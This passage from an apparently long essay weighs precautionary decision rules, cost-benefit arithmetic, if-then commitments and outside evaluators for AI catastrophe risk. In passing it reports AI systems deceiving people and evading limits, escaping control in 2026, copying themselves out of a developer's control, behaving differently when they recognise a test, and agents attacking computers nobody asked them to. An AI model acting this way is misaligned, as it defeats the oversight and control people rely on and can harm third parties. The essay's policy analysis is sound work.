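His everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks climate change fits too, and that people who disagree are really disputing whether the conditions hold.

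The probabilities relevant to a slowdown in AI development are clearly insecure, since informed forecasters who had debated for weeks still gave estimates as far apart as 0.12% and 20%.

The condition that people care little about the gains they would give up is much harder to meet. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more, and a person with a fatal illness would not consider earlier treatment a minor gain. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Extinction may qualify by that interpretation, but someone who lets people die now to avoid it still owes them a reason. A slowdown of a few months comes closer to meeting the condition than one of twenty years.

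Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome of carrying on. The condition about unacceptable outcomes does its work, though, only if the precaution guarantees something better, and a rival who doesn't slow down removes the guarantee. On the earlier scale, where catastrophe is a loss of 100 and protection costs 5, the possibilities are:

| | Slowing down prevents catastrophe | A rival continues and causes catastrophe anyway | There is no catastrophe either way |
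|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow down alone** | −5 | −105 | −5 |
| **Carry on** | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The worst case is −105 for slowing down and −100 for carrying on, so maximin recommends carrying on, even though it is supposed to be the cautious rule. If an agreement bound every rival and they all kept it, the middle column would disappear, the worst result of slowing down would be −5, and maximin would favour slowing down. Gardiner's rule can therefore support a joint slowdown while opposing one by a single company or country.

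Minimax regret, another rule proposed as the meaning of precaution, gives the opposite answer for the slowdown by one party. It compares how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in the same situation, and recommends the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. Slowing down alone falls short by at most 5, but carrying on could fall short by 95, so the rule recommends slowing down. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret partly because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case, and defends maximin.

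Whether the danger is realistic depends on the evidence for loss of control. Experiments and incidents show AI systems deceiving people or evading limits, but the claim that such behavior could lead to extinction still rests on argument. The danger meets this condition if a credible mechanism with some support is enough, but not if every step requires evidence.

Steel objects more generally that Gardiner's conditions describe an easy decision, in which many rules agree, so they don't show what to do when one of the conditions fails. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the rule doesn't match people's intuitions about the central cases, and that practices from navigation match those intuitions better. For AI, the conditions seem most useful as a list of what to argue about, particularly the rival and the value of earlier cures.

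### Steel's tests of consistency and efficiency

Steel replies to Sunstein by appealing to proportionality, the idea that a precaution should fit the plausibility and severity of the threat. He makes this precise with two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the rule that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test. He adds that nobody may use these comparisons to justify endless delay on the grounds of scientific uncertainty.

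He illustrates the consistency test with a preemptive war, such as the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A rule that recommends war to prevent a possible massacre will usually also recommend against it, because wars threaten mass death too. If every version of the principle that recommends the war also recommends against it, the principle cannot justify the war.

To apply the tests, Steel first sets a safety target and counts failure to meet it as the harm. He then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. For example, the target might be that no AI system capable of killing billions escapes human control. If the mere possibility of harm is enough evidence, the rule rules out a slowdown by one country, because a rival's system might escape instead. If some scientific evidence is required, the answer depends on how good the evidence about the rival is.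 Letting outside evaluators into the companies passes much more easily, since hardly anyone has produced evidence that evaluators could cause a catastrophe.

Using evaluators also has fewer side effects than a slowdown, but it isn't the efficient choice if it doesn't meet the safety target. Evaluators can find a dangerous system and have no power to stop it. A stronger measure would combine their access with a commitment to halt training if they found certain abilities. Steel's tests make it harder to recommend a precaution while ignoring its side effects, but they don't settle what the safety target should be. People who disagree about the target will still reach different conclusions.

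### How often precautions turn out to be unnecessary

Critics of the precautionary principle say it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. For the European Environment Agency's first collection of ignored warnings, published in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

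They read the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected danger and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger did not exist. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then national reviews, then individual studies.

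Only four cases passed:

- the US programme to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American limits on irradiating food to kill germs
- a US decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

In about a third of the 88 cases the danger was real, as with acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the precaution had created a new danger.

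Hansen and Tickner's evidence doesn't support their broad conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, less than 5%, but the share would rise to more than a third if all the unsettled dangers turned out to be imaginary. The sample is a bigger problem. Most of the cases came from a few works by writers who thought regulation excessive and picked cases they could argue about, so the review shows how often their accusations held up. To learn how often precautions are unnecessary, a researcher would have to start from a complete list of precautions, including uncontroversial ones.

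The review's definition of a regulatory false alarm also leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. A small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and vaccination rates fell in Britain even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Larger studies found no link. A listener deciding whether to believe a warning should still count this case as a false alarm.

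In the swine flu case, officials barely considered making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. One adviser suggested this, but others thought distribution would then take too long, and the government went ahead with vaccination. Some 40 million Americans got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time, which is fair because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist.

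### Precaution against innovation

Industry groups in Europe have promoted the innovation principle as a rival to the precautionary principle since 2013. The mild form is that lawmakers should assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. The strongest form reverses the super-strong precautionary principle, so that new technology is legal unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

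Kaivanto argues that the strong forms contradict each other but the weak forms don't, because both ask a regulator to count the cost of restricting something safe as well as the cost of permitting something dangerous. He combines them in a formula from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on imperfect tests. A regulator should restrict a technology if the likelihood ratio of the test results is above

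(chance it is safe ÷ chance it is dangerous) × (extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a missed danger)

With the earlier losses, a false alarm adds 5 to the loss from correctly leaving AI alone, and a missed danger adds 95 to the loss from a precaution that works. If the regulator's credence that AI is dangerous is 10%, the formula gives 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47, so the regulator should restrict AI unless the test results are more than twice as probable if AI is safe as they are if it is dangerous. At a credence of 1%, the formula gives about 5.2, so the regulator should permit AI unless the results are more than five times as probable if AI is dangerous as they are if it is safe.

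Kaivanto recommends a red light, without waiting for more research, when the figure is so low that practically no result would make the regulator permit the technology. He recommends a green light when it is so high that practically no result would justify a restriction. Figures in between fall in an amber zone, where the regulator waits and monitors. The amber zone shrinks as the tests get less informative. If they can't distinguish safe from dangerous, every result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener at 10% demands restrictions while the listener at 1% demands none. Kaivanto expects the same split when people stop trusting the scientists who run the tests.

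He favours regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product on a small scale, for a limited time and under supervision. The small scale limits the harm a mistake can do, so the regulator can stay in the amber zone and learn. He thinks this works for particular uses of AI, such as a medical device, but not for the general-purpose models behind them. The escapes in summer 2026 suggest one reason, which is that a small trial doesn't limit the harm if the system gets out of it.

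### The evidence for loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examines how informative 19 studies are about eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

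They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a term that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though often in artificial set-ups. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Two studies of whether AI can copy itself without help had conflicting results. No study was good enough to firmly establish that any of the properties was present, and none did well on whether its results would hold in the real world.

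The 19 studies are not a random sample either. Uuk and colleagues chose them partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones, so the evidence may look stronger than it is. But the studies covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so they include none of the incidents of 2026. The lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI and might have preferred a less restrained verdict.

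Uuk and colleagues think that weak evidence of an irreversible danger is a reason to gather better evidence, through independent testing and incident reports, rather than to dismiss the danger or raise short-term alarm. They also want regulators to demand less evidence for loss of control than for simpler dangers, because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities would be irresponsible. This is sensible, but the more regulators lower the standard, the closer the rule comes to the one Manson attacked.

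### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic applied a precautionary rule when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it activated the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. It described the step as precautionary and provisional. The safeguards made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and blocked requests for help with such weapons. Anthropic did not apply them to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released the same day.

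Anthropic's "cannot rule out" condition is narrower than the bare possibility that Manson objected to, though it sounds similar. Earlier models and Sonnet 4 passed Anthropic's tests, so the condition did not apply to every model. The decision also does well on Steel's tests. Filters and better security create no danger comparable to a biological weapon, and they have far smaller drawbacks than withholding the model, though they probably frustrated some biologists with legitimate questions.

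However, Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results itself. The rule was also fairly easy to obey, since the company could still sell the model. If "cannot rule out" had meant no release, Anthropic would have had a strong commercial reason to decide that it could rule out the danger.

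## Deciding how much to do now and what to have checked first

Anthropic could put safeguards on Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them, because the safeguards cost fairly little. Before paying for a more expensive measure, a listener should work out how probable the catastrophe must be to justify the price, and whether to find out more first.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a measure that costs C removes a fraction f of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is C + p × (1 − f) × L. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

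p = C ÷ (L × f)

The measure in the earlier examples cost 5 and protected against a loss of 100, so it broke even at a 5% chance of that loss if it always worked and at a 10% chance if it worked half the time.

A government needs to express L in money. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4,420 trillion. A $10 billion programme that removed 1% of the risk would break even if the probability of that loss were about 1 in 4,400. Each American would then pay about $29 to lower their own risk of death by about 1 in 440,000.

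This valuation leaves out foreigners and future generations, and counting them would lower the break-even point. It also treats extinction as only 340 million separate deaths. The total is about 150 times what Americans produce in a year, so nobody could pay it, and the valuation makes sense only for pricing small changes in risk.

A programme that passes this test may still not be the best use of the money. For example, a donor might count all eight billion people but be able to save a child from malaria for about $3,700. That donor should value each life at $3,700, because that sum could save a life elsewhere. For them, the same programme breaks even at about 3.4%, or 1 in 30.

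A wrong guess about effectiveness changes the answer as much as a wrong guess about the danger:

| Share of the risk that $10 billion removes | Break-even probability at $13 million a life |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 4,400 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 440 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 44 |
| 0.0001% | None, since it would have to exceed 100% |

The sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12%, about 1 in 830, would justify the programme in the first row but not the second. If nobody knows which row is right, the listener should use the average reduction in risk, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of removing 1% of the risk, and no effect otherwise, removes 0.1% on average. If the programme might also increase the risk, the average reduction could be zero or negative, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

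### A budget for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Toby Ord's published estimates, they derive a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

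Shulman and Thornley's programme would run for a decade and cost less than $400 billion. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They assume it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 American lives. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. On assumptions they find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

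The argument depends on the programme reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the paper defends that figure mainly by calling it a low bar. It claims that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of the possible worlds that fit the evidence about ours. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the programme would fail on the paper's cautious assumptions.

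The budget is also mostly about pandemics, with biological threats accounting for around 94% of itemised spending. That part has better support, because it would pay for itself just by making another pandemic like COVID-19 less likely, and such pandemics happen about once a century. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. By the same cautious arithmetic, that money would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself. This seems a modest requirement, but there is no record to check it against.

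Shulman and Thornley also want to limit what governments spend. A policy based on the value of all possible future people would justify extreme sacrifices, such as cutting Social Security to pay for sealed underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that voters would reject a government that tried this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids that result because it rules out measures that cost more than they are worth to the people paying for them. A $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

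Methods based on what people will pay have a further problem when the danger is large. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model to show that a higher risk of extinction makes people value the future less, because they may not be there to enjoy it. This makes long-term investments less attractive, including those that would reduce the risk. For example, if humanity had a 5% chance of dying out each year, a benefit 20 years away would have only a 36% chance of reaching anyone.

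### Spending a share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers only AI. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this response was the right size. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person in the US.

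In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives after about ten years. The risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's national output would remove half of that removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if nobody values future generations. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output across these runs. It was zero in about a third of them, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

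The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's own valuation of a life. Spending that share for ten years uses up about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the life a person would have left after the ten years at about 120 years' income, so removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only 0.4 years' income. The March 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. If the cost of all ten years is included, his assumptions imply that even the first dollars are worth spending only when the risk is above about 2.4%. The right amount to spend would then be nothing at a risk of 1%, but still a great deal at Hubinger's 10%.

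His assumption about effectiveness is also a guess, and a pessimistic one for small budgets. It implies that the first $10 billion removes about 0.012% of the risk, about 1/80 of the 1% assumed in the earlier example. The first money spent on a neglected problem may achieve far more, because researchers can start with the most promising work. A budget of tens of billions of dollars is therefore easier to defend than one of 8% of national income.

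### What a test is worth

Sometimes a listener can pay to learn more before choosing. The value of that information is how much it improves the decision on average. Suppose a claim has a 1% probability of being true, and the loss if it is true and nobody acts is 1,000. A measure that costs 10 would halve that loss. The measure breaks even at a probability of 2%, so without more evidence the listener shouldn't take it. The expected loss is 10 from doing nothing and 15 from acting at once.

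A test is available that raises the alarm in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 10% of cases where it is false. In 10,000 similar cases, the results would be:

| | Claim true | Claim false | Share of these results where the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| **All clear** | 20 | 8,910 | 0.2% |

The listener should act after an alarm, because the 7.5% chance that the claim is true is above the break-even point, and do nothing after an all clear. Over the 10,000 cases, acting on 1,070 alarms costs 10,700. Losses are 500 for each of the 80 true claims the test caught, or 40,000, and 1,000 for each of the 20 it missed, or 20,000. The total is 70,700, or 7.07 per case. Never acting loses an average of 10 per case, so the test is worth up to 2.93. Even a perfect test would be worth only 4.9, because the measure prevents only half the loss.

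A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If the test also raised the alarm in half the cases where the claim is false, an alarm would lift the listener's credence only to about 1.6%, still too low to act on. The original test would also be worth nothing to a listener who starts at 10%, because their credence after an all clear would still be about 2.4%, high enough to act on. A test is worth most to people whose credence is close to the break-even point, and at exactly 2% the original test is worth nearly 7.

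### Delay, and steps nobody can undo

Testing takes time, and the catastrophe may come first. This makes little difference for the listener at 1%, who wouldn't have acted without the test. Even if half the danger came before the result, testing would have an expected loss of about 9, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

A listener who puts the claim at 3% has more to lose by waiting. Acting at once has an expected loss of 25, and testing first reduces it to about 19 if the result is immediate. But if 60% of the danger came before the result, testing first would have an expected loss of about 26, so acting at once would be better. A temporary measure that gave the same protection until the result arrived would be better still, if the measure itself caused a loss of less than about 7.

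Waiting is more attractive when a step can't be reversed. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them. Publishing is worth 10 if the model is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, which the company thinks is 5% likely. The expected value of publishing now is 4.5. If waiting a year for a conclusive test reduces the benefit from 10 to 9, the expected value of waiting is 8.55, so waiting is better. But if the company could recall a dangerous model after a year, having lost only 10, publishing now would be worth 9, which is better than waiting.

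Protective measures can be irreversible too. A legislature may find it hard to abolish an agency it created for a danger that turned out not to exist. An expiry date on the agency helps, but an expiry date on a slowdown doesn't help a patient who dies before it ends.

### The evidence dilemma

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the government's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures a government takes early, on limited evidence, may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If it waits for strong evidence, a dangerous AI ability may appear too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

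Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell respond in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a government that wants evidence-based policy should start with rules that produce evidence. They propose 15, including model registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent risk assessments. These rules avoid part of the dilemma because they cost much less than a ban and would be useful whether or not the danger is real. A sceptic and a worried listener could both support them, each expecting the results to favour their side.

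Asking for more evidence fails if it becomes a reason never to decide, or if it leads companies to produce documents that nobody properly understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Writing one used to show that the writers understood the system, but people now work in a hurry and can have AI write a plausible one. Barrett and colleagues want the decision-maker to show that they can explain the argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

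No rule can produce evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, so a listener has to judge that part of the claim by comparing how likely they currently think it is with the break-even probability.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment settles in advance what someone will do if a test shows a particular danger. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 came from such a commitment. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that these commitments don't require anyone to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive. People who disagree about how likely that is can still agree on the plan, since the sceptics expect never to have to carry it out.

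A commitment loses value if people may not keep it. In the example above, the test was worth 2.93 because the listener always acted after an alarm. If the chance of that were only 50%, the test would be worth less than 1.5. Companies have strong reasons to break such promises, since a rival may take their customers while they stop. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed that a developer may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes the same threshold without them. This is understandable, because one company's restraint achieves less if another sells the same ability without protection, but it also lets the least careful company weaken everybody's commitments.

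The "if" in an if-then commitment can also fail. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues report that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. False alarms damage the commitment's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed. Some events fit no threshold, such as Mengesha's example of a model that copies itself out of the company's control but then fails to improve itself.

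He also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI companies that are unsure where the danger begins may behave the same way. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies and put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. Somebody would still have to establish that the emergency had happened.

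Governments also need to plan their responses in advance. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. From 2008 to 2020 its risk register ranked pandemic influenza highest, but the country's preparations didn't allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues therefore rate what a government can do across many imagined AI emergencies, instead of ranking the emergencies by probability. In their pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act with other countries came near the top under most decision rules, including cautious ones. With such ratings, a government could prepare before deciding whose probabilities to use. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities, each rated at most twice, so its ranking is only an illustration.

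### METR inside Anthropic

A test or threshold is only as good as the person who checks it, and the companies hold much of the evidence. An outside evaluator is a body independent of the claimant that gets access to test a claim on behalf of others. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR staff had begun to receive access like that of employees. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there were six of them and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

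Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the first step in the argument for catastrophe. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held around fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of AI models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

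Because METR had access to the private report, it could compare what Anthropic wrote there with what it told the public. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in the private report just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider with only the public version could not have noticed the difference.

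The public has to take much of the result on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help competitors move faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would say the same. METR could still share its main conclusions and explain how much they depended on the missing evidence, so readers are relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

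Gyges (2026) had already answered no in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with such ties might have to refuse the audit. METR's readiness to criticise Anthropic's wording and disclose the redactions is some evidence that it isn't simply protecting the company, but it doesn't show that METR has any authority Anthropic can't revoke.

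A finding about the speed of AI progress may change a listener's estimate of the risk only slightly, even if they trust it fully. Based on the 2026 expert forecasts, someone who thought rapid and slow progress equally likely would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 6%. If METR's report convinced them that rapid progress was 70% likely, their estimate would rise to 7.6%. That would change their decision only about measures that become worth taking at a risk between those two figures.

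### Assessors at OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations in the pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but is glad that OpenAI let in credible investigators at all when nobody was forcing it to.

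Their work bears on whether developers can reliably set a system's goals. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months examining whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

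The terms of an outside review matter as much as the questions it covers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Over six weeks, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published report will therefore cover models already on sale but omit the most capable ones, which outsiders have the least chance to examine.

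Apollo's terms also address the problem that employees may know things that aren't in any document. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rights help a listener, who is much less likely to mistake a report for an all clear if it lists its gaps.

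### Government testing

Taxpayers pay for government testing institutes, so the institutes don't need an AI company's goodwill for income. They usually do need it for access, unless a law requires the company to cooperate. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private evaluators including METR and Apollo. Outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI included their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It therefore chose which findings to include in those reports, though an institute could also publish separately.

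Tests of this kind can show whether a nearly finished model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, but they reveal less about how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo does embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is sound because an inspector who arrives just before release can't prevent an accident that happened during training.

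## How philanthropists have handled such claims

Donors can't order a company to open its records, and when they first heard warnings about superintelligence, there was hardly anything to inspect. Holden Karnofsky has described publicly, in unusual detail, how one funder dealt with this. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with well-measured results, and met people who were worried about AI that same year. For years he declined to recommend their work. He later led Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which grew out of GiveWell and became a major funder of AI safety.

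### Discounting estimates with little behind them

In a 2010 GiveWell post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think donors could do much good through the Singularity Institute, which later became Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some people told him that because so much was at stake, charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones, however small their chance of success.

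GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) gives the example of a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars, which is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Three perfect reviews then produce a score of about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce about 4.70.

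Estimates of a charity's value don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of their likely error instead. He had asked Dario Amodei, years before Anthropic existed, to work out the mathematics. Suppose the value of ordinary actions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve too, then

adjusted value = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)

where the error is the standard deviation of the estimate.

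| Estimated value | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

The adjustment moves unreliable estimates towards the average, as Smith and Winkler's does. In the last two rows, the error is as large as the estimate, and the bigger claim is worth less after the adjustment. A mugger therefore gains nothing by raising his offer without adding evidence.

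That result depends on the error growing with the claim. An estimate of 100 with an error of only 1 would still be worth 50. The result also depends on the bell curve, which makes an action 100 times better than usual practically impossible. If a few actions really are that good, the formula will discount them along with the muggings. Karnofsky admitted that it was hard to say which charities belong in the average, and he trusted his informal objections more than the formula. One of those objections was that donors who take such estimates literally give charities no reason to disclose how their programmes are going.

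### The objections of 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute, which hoped to develop a theory for building a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit human values. Even if the Institute had developed such a theory and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for safety, he would put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched the system on. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

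Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool, as opposed to an agent that acts on its own conclusions. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. He expected advanced AI to work the same way. Finally, he argued that the Institute's theory would matter only if AI developed along one rather specific path. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would be irrelevant or unimportant.

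Karnofsky declined to fund the Institute because he doubted its plan would work. He was, if anything, more pessimistic about the plan than the Institute was, and he did not claim that superintelligence would be safe.

His prediction about tools has held up badly. Companies now sell agents, and OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. His prediction about the theory looks better, since developers train today's models on data instead of writing a set of values into them.

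Since he couldn't test the Institute's theory, Karnofsky also looked at things he could check. He found few impressive endorsements and few achievements recognisable to outsiders. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, about 22% of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, read a draft and accepted that the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered in the Institute's writing. Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour. He advised donors who were set on reducing existential risk to put money aside for better organisations, since the Institute wouldn't be good at working on a problem just because no other group was doing so.

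### What changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described himself as an advocate of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, traces the change mainly to the question of why so few people with relevant expertise supported the Institute's arguments. In 2012 he had assumed that experts had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to give them.

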